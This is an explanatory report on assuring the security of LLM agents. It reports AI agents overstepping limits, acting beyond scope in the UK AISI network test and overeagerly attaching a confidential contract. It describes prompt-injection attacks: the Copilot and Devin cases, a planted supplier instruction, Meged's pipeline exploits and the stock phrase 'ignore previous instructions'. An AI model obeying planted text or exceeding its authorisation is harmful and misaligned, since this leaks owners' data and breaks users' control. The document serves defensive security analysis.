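# Security assurance for LLM agents when the flaw is in behaviour, not code

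## What are behavioural flaws, and what does security assurance require?

In an LLM agent, a large language model (LLM), which is a neural network trained to predict text, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a file search or a mail account. Security assurance for LLM agents means producing evidence that such a system keeps to what its owner authorised. For conventional software, much of this evidence comes from the code, since the code largely determines what the program does. *AgentLens* (2026), a paper on auditing agents, adds that an agent's behaviour also depends on natural-language instructions, the model's planning, the use of tools and the context built up over many exchanges. An agent can therefore send a confidential file to an outsider even when every line of its code works as intended. The fault in such a case is a behavioural flaw, which is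 a tendency of the model to choose actions that break a security requirement although the code runs as written.

### The agent loop

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as AI models that act on behalf of people by calling tools in a loop. The ordinary code around the model, called the harness, builds prompts, runs tool calls and checks permissions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the loop in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. Other kinds of agents use the same loop.

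The harness first assembles a prompt. In Codex, this contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools (with each tool's name, description and parameters), facts about the environment and then the user's request. Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. System messages rank highest, followed by developer, user and assistant messages. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software samples one and adds it to the sequence. This process repeats until the output is complete. Because of the sampling, the same prompt can produce different outputs.

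If the model's output is a final message to the user, the loop ends. Otherwise the output contains a tool call, which is text in an agreed format requesting that the harness perform an action. To read a file, for example, the model in Codex outputs the tool name "shell", the command to run and the directory to run it in. The harness parses this text, runs the command, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The prompt grows with every cycle, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. The full sequence of inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results in one run is its trajectory.

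The model cannot open a mailbox or delete a file by itself. The harness carries out these actions, so ordinary code can inspect each request first and refuse it. Developers decide how much to inspect. In Codex, the sandbox that limits access to files and the network covers only the built-in shell tool, and external tools that users connect need their own safeguards. The cycle also creates a security risk, because results return to the same prompt that holds the user's request. Once the agent has read a web page or a message, a stranger's words influence which token the model generates next.

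### An email assistant and four ways it can fail

Suppose a purchasing manager uses an email assistant that can read mail, search files and send mail. A supplier has written to ask whether the firm can take a delivery on 14 May, and the manager types "answer the supplier's question about delivery". If all goes well, the model reads the supplier's message, searches the files for the delivery arrangements and finds the firm's contract with a haulage company, which lists the collection days. It then sends the supplier one sentence saying that 14 May is fine. Under its rules, the assistant may write only to people already in the correspondence, and it may not send a company document to an outsider unless the manager asked it to send that document.

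The programmers meant the harness to enforce the rule on recipients, with a function along these lines:

```python
def send_mail(to, body, attachments):
    if not recipient_allowed(to):
        return "refused: unknown recipient"
    mail_server.send(to, body, attachments)
```

Suppose the programmers left out the check for unknown addresses. The model copies a wrong address from an old message, and the reply goes to a stranger. The design relied on the harness to catch this kind of model error, but the two lines of code that do so are missing. Once the programmers add them, the harness refuses every unknown address, whatever the model outputs.

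An over-broad access token is a configuration fault. The token is the credential that the harness presents to the file server, and it determines which files the server will return. The assistant needs the purchasing folder, but an administrator issued a token for the whole company drive. A search for "delivery" therefore also returns a confidential board paper on closing the warehouse. The paper's contents enter the prompt and can then appear in a reply. Christodorescu and colleagues report a real case of excessive permission in Devin, a coding agent with a tool that could make any network port public. An attacker's web page induced Devin to start a web server exposing its entire file system and then to open that server to the internet.

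Conventional code faults are easy to overlook in a field focused on models. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) argues that current work on agent safety examines the model, third-party content or the agent's outward behaviour, and assumes the code in between is correct.

Suppose the recipient check is in place and the token is narrow. Below the question about 14 May, the supplier's email also says that assistants processing the message should attach the current haulage contract for the supplier's records. The model treats this as part of its task and attaches the contract, which shows the supplier what the firm pays for transport. The recipient check passes because the supplier is part of the correspondence. The token is no wider than the job requires, since the assistant needed the contract to look up the collection days. The harness receives a well-formed tool call and executes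 it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how attackers could exploit Microsoft 365 Copilot in much the same way. A malicious message carried a hidden prompt, and when the user asked for a summary, Copilot searched for sensitive data and placed it, in disguised form, inside a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker.

The model can also send the haulage contract outside the firm when there is no attacker. In this case, the supplier's email contains only the question. The model looks up the collection days, replies that 14 May is fine and attaches the contract to support its answer. It took "answer" to include supporting documents, but the manager wanted only a yes or no. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term "overeager behavior" for an agent that is trying to help but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve, and calls it tricky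 to catch because no hostile reasoning accompanies it. The final tool call can be identical, including the recipient and attachment, to the one that the supplier's planted sentence produced.

Obeying the email and needlessly attaching the contract are behavioural flaws. The code works as designed in both cases. Because a behavioural flaw is a tendency, it may not appear in every run. The model might attach the contract in one run out of fifty and answer properly in the rest, so a single good run is weak evidence that the flaw is absent.

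A rule against attachments would have stopped both, so both could be called design faults of the harness. Such a rule would limit the damage and may well be the right repair, but the model's tendency would remain. It would show up wherever the rule doesn't apply, for instance if the model typed the haulage rates into the body of the reply. Flaws of different kinds also combine. Without the recipient check, the planted sentence could have named any address. Christodorescu and colleagues trace the Copilot attack to several causes, including excessive privilege and unverified actions.

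### Security and the grounds for believing in it

Security assurance concerns whether anyone has good reason to believe that the assistant does not leak documents, which is a separate question from whether it does. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines assurance as "the grounds for justified confidence" that a claim "has been or will be achieved". Assurance therefore requires a stated claim, such as that the email assistant sends no company document to an outsider unless the manager asked for this. The evidence for the claim must be relevant, accurate, credible and sufficient for experts to reach a reasoned conclusion.

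A system can be secure without its owner having any assurance of it. For example, an assistant might never leak a contract, although nobody has examined whether it would. Trusting a protection that nobody has tested is more dangerous. A vendor might add a filter for suspicious emails, and the owner might begin to trust the assistant with more, although nobody has established how well the filter works. NIST calls this sort of protection veneer security, and the guide counts reliance on mere compliance as a form of it.

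Definitions of assurance differ in whether they cover only security controls or any security claim, and the difference matters for agents. NIST's glossary entry *Security Assurance* lists six definitions, three of which concern only whether a system's security features or controls work. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025), a white paper on practice at Google, likewise defines the goal as high confidence that controls "accurately mediate and enforce" security policies. It separates this from the wider work of building the controls, much as a factory separates quality assurance from production. Under the narrow definition, the assistant could pass if it has a recipient check and a well-chosen token, because both controls can work perfectly while the haulage contract still goes out. The broader definition fits behavioural flaws better because it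 also covers claims about what the assistant does, such as whether it sends the contract.

It also makes the task harder, because the claim is negative. NIST's guide calls for judgments about what a system "cannot do, will not do, or cannot be forced to do". The planted sentence in the supplier's email concerns what the assistant can be forced to do, and the over-helpful attachment concerns what it will do unprompted. According to the guide, such judgments cannot rest solely on compliance, functional testing or penetration tests (attacks that testers stage), because testing can reveal errors but cannot show that none exist. The guide ranks assertion as the weakest basis for assurance, test and analysis above it, and structured reasoning from evidence to claim, as in an assurance case, as the strongest.

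### Methods and concepts from software security

In a code review, a person reads a program's code and judges whether it does what it should. A reviewer of the email assistant would open the function that sends mail, look for the recipient check and find it missing. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) describes manual review as increasingly strained by the volume of code that programmers now produce with AI.

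Static analysis examines code automatically without running it, and finds only the kinds of fault its rules describe. Given a suitable rule, an analyser could scan the assistant's harness for calls to the mail server made without a prior check. *Agent Audit* (2026) extends the method from an agent's Python code to its configuration files, which can contain faults in credentials and tool settings.

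Taint analysis is static analysis that traces untrusted data through a program. Semgrep, which makes a taint analysis tool, explains that data from a source counts as tainted, and the tool reports a finding if that data reaches a dangerous operation, the sink, without first passing through a sanitiser that makes it safe. In the email assistant, the address in the model's tool call is a source, the mail server's send operation is a sink, and the recipient check acts as a sanitiser. GitHub's *Using flow state for precise data flow analysis* describes the task as finding a path from source to sink that avoids every sanitiser, and such a path exists in the email assistant without the check. The recipient check returns only yes or no and leaves the address unchanged. GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026) describes how developers can declare this type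 of check in a data file for GitHub's analyser, CodeQL, which then stops tracing along the branch that the check guards. Taint analysis follows data through code, so it loses track of the supplier's text when that text enters the model.

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. For the rule on recipients, it includes the harness's check and the mail server. If the only thing that forbids sending documents is a sentence in the prompt, the trusted computing base also includes the model. Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as a break with earlier practice, in which the trusted parts behaved predictably. If a gatekeeper refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can still get the other 1% through. NIST's guide recommends having as few trusted parts as practicable, partly because each one requires costly analysis.

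Prompt injection is text from an untrusted party that the model treats as an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, as the supplier's planted sentence did. In a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the text to the database separately from the command. An LLM doesn't have this separation, because it processes both instructions and data as tokens from which to predict the next one. An agent also can't ignore every request it reads. If the supplier asks for a copy of the reply to go to its warehouse, the manager may well want the assistant to comply. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish useful instructions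 from harmful ones by where they come from and how far they change the task.

A confused deputy is a program induced to misuse its authority by someone who has less. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler with permission to write usage statistics into its home directory. A user asked it to write debugging output to a file in that directory that held the billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. Hardy observes that the code had been correct until the operators gave the compiler that permission. His remedy was to have each caller supply a reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it, so that the compiler could keep the user's authority separate from its own.

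The email assistant is a confused deputy when it uses the manager's access to fetch a contract for the supplier. David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be repaired, whereas LLMs are "inherently confusable", so designers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. The case in which the model attached the contract unasked is different because nobody tricked the model, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped the document from leaving the firm.

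## What can code review and static analysis find in an agent?

Code review and static analysis can find many of the faults in an agent's harness, as long as the reviewer or the analysis rules cover the operations that agents perform. The harness is ordinary code, so both methods apply with little change. Its faults do more damage than the same faults would elsewhere because the harness has access to the user's files, passwords and accounts, and one missing check can let a stranger reach them by sending a message.

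### ClawAudit and the OpenClaw advisories

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer and can use the command line, the browser, stored passwords and messaging accounts. Its developers have published hundreds of security advisories, or public notices of flaws. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* uses these advisories to build and test ClawAudit, a set of static-analysis rules from June 2026.

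The researchers started from a threat model, a systematic account of what could go wrong and where. They mapped the flow of data through OpenClaw and marked the points where outside data reaches something privileged, such as where the model's output becomes a system command. At each point they asked what an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed and what code stood between the two. They classified the threats using STRIDE, a standard list of six: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They left out repudiation, which concerns audit logs, and most denial of service, which shows up only in a running program. They split tampering in two because untrusted text entering a prompt passes through different code from untrusted data steering a tool. This gave five categories of weakness.

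| Category | What goes wrong | Semgrep rules | CodeQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Untrusted text enters the prompt or the agent's memory as if it were a trusted instruction | 3 | 4 |
| Tool and skill execution | Data from the model or a user alters a command, a file path or the loading of an add-on | 5 | 3 |
| Permission and isolation | An operation reaches further into the computer than it should | 14 | 12 |
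| Network and communication | The harness fetches a dangerous address or writes passwords into a log | 13 | 7 |
| Authentication and authorisation | The harness acts without properly checking who is asking | 9 | 4 |

Three more Semgrep rules, for flaws in how web pages display data, bring the totals to 47 rules and 30 queries.

Many of the rules look for a risky operation with no check near it. For example, if the harness joins a folder name to a file name that came from outside, a file name containing "../" can lead out of the folder, so safe code checks that the resulting path is still inside it. One CodeQL query looks for a call that joins paths and takes an argument with a name like "filename" or "userpath", in a function that calls none of a short list of checking functions. The query relies on the argument's name alone and doesn't establish that the value came from outside.

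For the test, the researchers collected all 602 advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They could recover usable code from just before the fix for 446 of them, which they named OpenClawBench. They wrote the rules from the 229 advisories in this set published before 1 April, and gathered the other 217 only after the rules were final.

On those 217 held-out advisories, Semgrep's standard rules had a recall of 21.7%, the share of known flaws they found. Adding ClawAudit's rules raised this to 66.8%, and raised CodeQL's recall from 13.8% to 75.1%. The standard rules mostly describe faults in web applications, and the two standard sets together reached only 31.3%. The difference was clearest for symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Semgrep's standard rules caught none of the 15 symbolic-link flaws in the full collection, while each tool caught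 13 with ClawAudit's rules. Recall on the held-out advisories was within four percentage points of recall on the earlier ones, so the rules were not simply fitted to past bugs. The researchers tested only OpenClaw, so it is unknown whether the rules would work as well on another agent.

The scoring is generous because ClawAudit gets credit for an advisory if it reports anything in a file that the fix changed, even a different fault. On the full OpenClaw code, the rules produce about one finding for every five files, so some of the credited detections are probably coincidences. The benchmark contains no matching examples of sound code, so the researchers could not use it to estimate how many.

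Precision, the share of findings that are correct, was much lower. The researchers ran the rules on the entire OpenClaw codebase as of 5 June 2026 and got 3,473 findings from Semgrep and 3,756 from CodeQL. They examined 25 from each tool, and only three in each sample matched the rule's pattern, a precision of 12%. One person judged the samples, which were small enough that the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Code can also match a pattern without being exploitable, so the share of exploitable flaws may be even lower. All six correct findings came from narrow rules. The rules that produced the most findings, including one for file paths like the query above, had no correct ones in the samples.

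In full taint analysis of the OpenClaw code, 21 of the 104 queries in CodeQL's standard set, including the one for command injection, did not finish within four hours each.

Some code faults remained hard to find even with the new rules. Recall for lists of forbidden inputs that lacked an entry was only 37.5% with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL, because the code does not show which entry is missing. The researchers also exclude from their categories any failure that depends on "the model's semantic judgment". The 75.1% is therefore a share of flaws that programmers had fixed by changing code, and does not measure how often a model would obey the supplier's planted sentence.

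### Analysers that cover more than the source code

ClawAudit reads only source code, whereas the tool in *Agent Audit* also parses the files that configure connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools to an agent. From these files it can report, for example, a tool server with access to too much of the disk, or a password left in the settings. It gives more weight to findings in functions that the programmer has marked as tools, because their arguments may come from the model. A separate command connects to a running tool server and checks its tool descriptions for planted instructions. The model reads these descriptions when it chooses a tool, so an attacker who can edit one can influence the choice.

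Agent Audit's developers tested it on 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep found 10 and raised none. Semgrep missed all ten of the vulnerabilities in MCP settings.

The developers built this benchmark themselves, and Agent Audit did less well in an outside trial. *AgentLens* ran it on Langflow, a program for building agents, and could confirm none of its findings. On Aider, a coding agent, *AgentLens* confirmed three. Some of the Langflow reports concerned dummy keys in test files. *AgentLens* was comparing Agent Audit with its own tool, and it counted only flaws with a real effect when the agent runs, a stricter standard than a match with an annotated line of code. Even so, the gap suggests that a high score on small prepared samples is weak evidence of how the tool performs on a large program.

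Reviewers spend much of their time finding out what surrounds a suspicious line. For example, three tools might each run a system command. The first passes on whatever the model supplied, the second replaces the model's text with a fixed command, and the third checks the text against a list of permitted commands. A search for the dangerous operation reports all three alike. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes AgentSecGraph, which starts from the operation and works backwards. It records where the data may have come from, whether it passes from a less trusted source to a more privileged operation, and which checks might constrain it.

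Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 agent repositories and identified 23,866 sensitive operations. The tool found evidence linking 41% of them to a recognised source of input, and found a possible check for 13%. A sensitive operation is not necessarily a vulnerability. In a separate exercise, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours, of which one was a confirmed vulnerability, one awaited disclosure and 20 had safeguards or limits on use that made them acceptable under the conditions tested.

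In nine held-out cases, AgentSecGraph preserved 91.1% of the relevant context, compared with 20% for a report that named only the operation. This measures how much information a reviewer receives, so detection accuracy could still be low. The evidence on trust crossings is weaker. In the large run, their counts were identical to those for data dependencies, so Cui treats the two as a single measurement.

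A tool's description can also be wrong about what the tool does. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that returns a forecast and also sends the contents of a password file to an outside address. The model is given only the description, so it cannot detect this. The ACaM analyser works out from the code what each tool can do, such as read a secret, write to shared memory or contact an outside server. Static analysis establishes whatever the code determines, and an LLM judges the rest, such as whether a condition amounts to a permission check. The LLM cannot overrule facts established by static analysis.

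ACaM then combines the tools into one graph, because tools that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. One tool might fetch news and keep its access key in shared memory, while another sends everything in shared memory to a server that stores the user's preferences. Using both tools sends the key to that server, though neither tool's description mentions this.

Santra and colleagues assembled 43 real agents. They hand-annotated 24 agents for a controlled test, ten of them originals and 14 of them copies with hidden leaks planted in them. ACaM identified the tools' capabilities with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 98.3%. Without the LLM it scored 93.4%, which suggests that the code alone determines most of what a tool can do. ACaM scored 0.980 out of 1 at reconstructing the planted leaks, compared with 0.903 for the best LLM working alone. The LLMs usually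 identified the right secret and where it left the agent, but missed steps in between.

In the 43 unmodified agents, ACaM reported 123 paths that led to code execution or exposed credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each path exists in the code. They built working attacks for ten serious findings. In two of these, the agent loaded a data file that the attacker had altered and ran the attacker's code at start-up, before the model had made any decision, so improving the model would not prevent these attacks.

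ACaM also reported 1,692 paths for indirect prompt injection, which a separate AI agent checked. Santra and colleagues describe this exposure as "open by construction" because any untrusted text an agent takes in could act as an instruction. The analysis makes the worst-case assumption that once outside text reaches the model, any tool the model can call may receive it.

AgentLens goes further by checking whether a suspected weakness has an effect in practice. It also builds a graph of the agent, and attaches to it the agent's existing safeguards and known weaknesses, some from public databases and some from an LLM's scan of the code. It then searches for chains that connect outside input to a dangerous operation. For each chain, an LLM writes a test input and a short conversation in which to deliver it, and AgentLens runs the agent to see what happens.

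A flaw in Aider shows why the chain of functions matters. One function finds a web address in the user's message and asks the user to confirm the fetch, and a second function fetches the page. Neither checks whether the address belongs to an internal network, and the user's confirmation doesn't supply that check. A document from an attacker can therefore lead Aider to request an internal address.

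*AgentLens* reports 70 chains across five coding agents, and 44 of them proved to be real vulnerabilities when the agent ran. Twelve have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The number of flaws it missed in these agents is unknown. In a separate test, AgentLens found 15 of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, while the underlying LLM on its own found at most two.

AgentLens is only partly a static method because its last stage runs the agent, and a purely static method would miss some of what it finds. In at least four of the 12 catalogued cases, one in Aider and three in the coding agent Roo-Code, the attacker's instructions came from code comments, a documentation file or a tool's response. The catalogue lists these four as code injection, but they are also indirect prompt injection.

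### The case for blaming the harness

Some security researchers place the vulnerability in the harness even when an attack begins with prompt injection. Elad Meged of the security firm Novee tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the automated pipelines that these companies use for their own public code. The agents read bug reports and code changes submitted by strangers, and they act without a person approving each step. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says that "prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism" and that the vulnerabilities lay in the harness's decisions about what to trust.

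In each attack, one part of the harness classified an action or a file as safe, and a later part relied on that classification where it no longer held. In Anthropic's pipeline, the harness approved commands that looked harmless and then published their output by default, which exposed secrets. At execution time, Google's Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had configured. In OpenAI's pipeline, two stages shared a workspace, and the second trusted material that an attacker could plant through the first.

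A person can find such faults by reading the harness with this pattern in mind. Meged advises teams to trace every path by which an agent's output, or anything the agent can influence, reaches a later stage with different privileges. This is a form of code review, and ACaM automates part of it by searching for chains across tools.

All three companies issued fixes, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. In an advisory with the maximum severity score of 10.0, Google described its change as an update to the trust model. Anthropic paid Meged bounties over several rounds of reports. He said each patch closed the specific hole but also showed him where the company now drew the line between safe and unsafe, and so where to look next. In the final round, he still recovered secrets through a channel that every earlier fix had left open.

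The patches fixed individual bugs but left the underlying assumption that a safety judgement made early in a pipeline still holds later. Meged proposes checking again when a later stage uses the result. The patches also don't fix what other organisations have built. SC Media reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

Other teams have also found serious harness flaws, including eleven across six frameworks for building agents that Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point disclosed, according to the blog post *Black Hat 2026* (2026). Researchers at Wiz, another security company, found that six coding assistants mishandled symbolic links, the same weakness that Semgrep's standard rules missed in all 15 OpenClaw cases. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* explains that a malicious project could contain a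 link that looked like an ordinary settings file but led to a sensitive file outside the project. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning included the link's real destination, but the approval prompt showed the user only the harmless name.

Amazon, Google and Cursor rated the problem high or critical and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that the user had chosen to trust the folder and had approved the edit, although current versions of Claude Code do resolve such links. The companies disagreed about what the user's approval covered, which a static analyser cannot settle.

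Some agent vulnerabilities do not involve the model. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI let developers pin a plug-in to a reviewed version. None of the four checked that the code it fetched matched that version, so an attacker who controlled the plug-in's source could substitute other code. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released patches. Microsoft had not by mid-September, and Google had deprecated Gemini CLI without fixing it.

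This is good reason to audit the harness early, since its flaws can be severe and a sound repair holds whatever the model outputs. Meged's claim is harder to extend to every agent. In the pipelines he attacked, nobody wanted secrets to appear in public, so the harness could forbid it outright. But the purchasing manager sometimes wants the email assistant to send a contract to a supplier. The same tool call can therefore be right on one occasion and wrong on another, and when it is wrong, the fault lies in the model's choice.

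### Which of the email assistant's failures would these tools report?

Code review and static analysis are best suited to finding the missing recipient check. A reviewer who knew the recipient policy would notice that the check was missing, and a static analysis rule in ClawAudit's style would report any function that sends mail without first calling `recipient_allowed`. Someone at the firm would have to write that rule, because a general rule set cannot include the name of a function specific to one company's program.

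Configuration analysis could catch the over-broad token, but only if a file states which folders the token opens. Agent Audit reports excessive file access that appears in the settings it reads. If the settings contain only the token, and the list of folders it opens is kept on the file server, nothing in the repository reveals the fault. AgentSecGraph doesn't infer such permissions either. A reviewer would have to look at the server and know that the assistant needs only the purchasing folder.

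The tools would not report the model's tendency to follow the supplier's planted sentence. A capability analysis like ACaM's could correctly report that outside mail reaches the model and that the model can search files and send messages, which would be useful for limiting the damage. But the report would be the same however often the model follows planted sentences, because the code is the same. AgentLens might expose the tendency, but only when it runs the assistant with test messages, which is behavioural testing.

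The analysers have even less to report when the model attaches the contract without being asked. Both tools are authorised, the supplier is a permitted recipient, and the email contains no hostile text. An analyser could list a path from the company's files to outgoing mail, but the assistant needs that path to send documents when the manager asks.

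## Why do code review, static analysis and ordinary tests miss behavioural flaws?

Code review and static analysis can show which actions the harness permits. A behavioural flaw lies in which of those actions the model chooses, and the harness's code does not determine that choice. Ordinary tests do run the system, but they usually check one fixed input against one expected result, which reveals little about a component that responds differently to different texts. These gaps have several separate causes, so fixing one does not fix the others.

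### Data flow through the model

Reduced to four lines, the email assistant handles the supplier's message like this:

```python
mail = read_mail(message_id)       # source: a stranger wrote this text
prompt = rules + request + mail
call = model(prompt)
send_mail(call.to, call.body, call.attachments)      # leads to the sink
```

At the third line, a taint analyser must determine whether the taint on `prompt` carries over to `call`. For an ordinary function, it can derive this from the function's code or use a summary of which inputs affect which outputs. The code behind `model` multiplies the prompt by billions of learned numbers and contains nothing about suppliers or contracts, so whoever configures the analyser has to supply the summary.

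A taint analyser can let taint pass from every model input to every output, as ACaM does. It then reports that the supplier's text can influence the recipient, the body and the attachments. If it instead treats the model as a sanitiser, it reports nothing. Either way, the result is the same for a model that always obeys planted sentences as for one that never does.

In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that CodeQL and Semgrep treat a model's output as opaque, so they lose any data flow that passes through the model. The researchers tested the alternative of letting all taint through, which treats the output as tainted whenever the prompt is. They used 353 pairs from 62 Python files, each pairing a value inserted into a prompt with a dangerous operation. Three reviewers judged that an attacker's content could reach the operation in 110 pairs.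 Letting all taint through found all 110 but also raised 243 false alarms, a precision of 31.2%.

Their own tool, PRISM, takes a middle course by labelling what the model did with each inserted value, such as copying it, paraphrasing it, reducing it to a yes or no, or ignoring it. It stops taint only if all the labels indicate that the value left no trace in the output. For the remaining values, an LLM judges whether the output can reach the dangerous operation. At its best, PRISM had a precision of 72.5% and a recall of 93.6%. Xu and colleagues claim soundness only relative to the labels, because the labels come from observed outputs and a wrong one can hide a real flow.

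PRISM would still not distinguish a good email assistant from a bad one. The supplier's text must influence the reply for the assistant to answer the question about 14 May. A correct analysis would report that influence whether or not the assistant also sends the contract.

The planted sentence may also leave no words in the tool call. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish text that the model rewrites from text that only affects which action it takes. The call that attaches the contract contains the supplier's address and the name of the firm's own file, but nothing from the planted sentence. Their tool, NeuroTaint, looks for this kind of influence in the logs of finished runs by checking whether the action would still have happened if neutral text had replaced the suspect text. It reached an F1 score of 0.928 on their own benchmark, but it needs a run to examine,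 which a static analyser doesn't have.

### No sanitiser exists for meaning

Taint analysis works well against SQL injection because programmers have a reliable way to make input safe. Suppose a web form lets staff look up a supplier's telephone number. With a parameterised query, the program sends the database the command `SELECT phone FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?` and passes the name separately. The database treats the separate value only as a name, so if someone types a command into the form, the database looks for a supplier with that name and finds none. An analyser that recognises the parameterised query can stop tracing there, because the query handles every possible input safely.

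An LLM has no separation between instructions and data for a defence to enforce because, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can try to detect injected instructions, mark outside text as data, or train the model to prioritise its real instructions. In his view, all three impose a distinction that the technology doesn't make, so prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can keep rephrasing them. The supplier's planted sentence contains no such phrase and is worded as a request for a contract for the supplier's records, which an honest supplier might also make.

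This can also make the results of static analysis misleading. A developer could write a function called `remove_injections`, pass the supplier's mail through it and declare it a sanitiser. Because of that declaration alone, the analyser would stop tracing at the function and report no path, although some planted sentences would get through.

MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the prompt injection entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (a public catalogue of software flaw types), rates sanitising user input as highly effective, which appears to contradict David C. One of its examples shows that this holds when input can be limited to a fixed format. A program takes two CWE identifiers, such as CWE-77, and asks a chatbot to explain the difference. An attacker adds an instruction after one of them. The fix is to accept only "CWE", a hyphen and digits, which leaves no room for an instruction. An email assistant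 cannot use this fix because it has to accept ordinary prose. MITRE also notes that indirect prompt injection might belong under a different weakness, so David C's account is the better guide for the email assistant.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

A reviewer needs something to compare the code with. The recipient check has a written rule, so the reviewer can see whether the code applies it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that phone apps usually allow this kind of comparison too. An Android developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and chooses its permissions from a list, and an analyst can look in the code for the reason behind each one. An agent's task, however, comes from the user's latest request, and the right permissions change with it. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then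 to summarise the same issue. The agent needs to write in one comment box for the first request and only to read for the second, so nobody can set the narrowest safe policy before the requests arrive.

The email assistant has a written rule that it may send a document to an outsider only if the manager asks it to. Whether "answer the supplier's question about delivery" counts as a request to send the haulage contract is a matter of interpretation, which the manager has never settled in writing. A reviewer would find the rule in the prompt and the attachment function in the harness, and both would look correct.

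Specialists leave such gaps too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether agents could break into a simulated network. It named several systems as out of scope and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, UK AISI found agents acting beyond the scope of the test. It counted 19 such cases, 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet access, and the institute regards this as a possible contributing cause. A reviewer who checked the setup against the written instructions would have found part of the institute's intended boundary missing from both.

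### Variation between runs and between wordings

A test that runs once will usually miss a flaw that appears in one run out of fifty. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found the same problem in whole evaluations, where the conclusions changed when only the sample of outputs was different.

Sampling causes part of this variation. Developers can switch it off by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, but outputs can still differ. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server groups requests from several users into batches, and that batch size affects how the server splits up long sums. Computers round at each step of an addition, so a different order gives a slightly different total, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. The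 software developer Simon Willison quotes a finding from the company Thinking Machines Lab that almost all hosted models are non-deterministic mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, varies. The company's engineers wrote replacement routines whose results do not depend on batch size, and LMSYS built on them in SGLang, its software for running models.

Suppose the firm uses such a system and removes all the randomness. The supplier's email about 14 May now produces the same reply every time, so one test is enough to show what happens with that email. But if another supplier writes "Could we bring it on the 14th?", the input is different, and the model may attach the contract to its answer every time. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that a small change in wording, spelling or even spacing can alter a response dramatically. It treats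 this sensitivity separately from non-determinism and suggests testing for it by inserting spaces, swapping characters and having an LLM rewrite the prompt.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure each problem separately. For consistency, they run a task several times under identical conditions and compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An assistant that fails one run in fifty scores 0.92, and one that fails half the time scores 0. An assistant that attaches the contract in every run scores a perfect 1, because the measure depends only on whether the results are the same, not on whether they are good. For robustness to wording, they divide the success rate on paraphrased requests by the rate on the original ones, and cap the result at 1. A fully deterministic assistant can be perfectly consistent and still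 score badly on this second measure. The paper covers natural variation, not attacks, so its paraphrases are milder than the wordings an attacker would look for.

Developers can change the wording themselves without suspecting any effect on security. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) converted tool descriptions from a structured format into plain text with the same content, and measured how well models told harmful requests from benign ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose in all three comparisons, in one case from 0.740 to 0.885. The reverse change, from plain text to a structured format, would look like tidying up in a code review.

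### Code coverage and untried texts

Test coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that its tests execute. It is informative for the harness, where it is often low. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied the harness code that depends on the model's output in ten widely used agents. On average, the developers' tests executed 44% of this code's lines and 41% of its branches. Line coverage ranged from 5% in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code. When the researchers planted small faults in this code, the tests caught an average of 33.6% of them. A test generator they built for such code found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, so better coverage of the harness is worth having.

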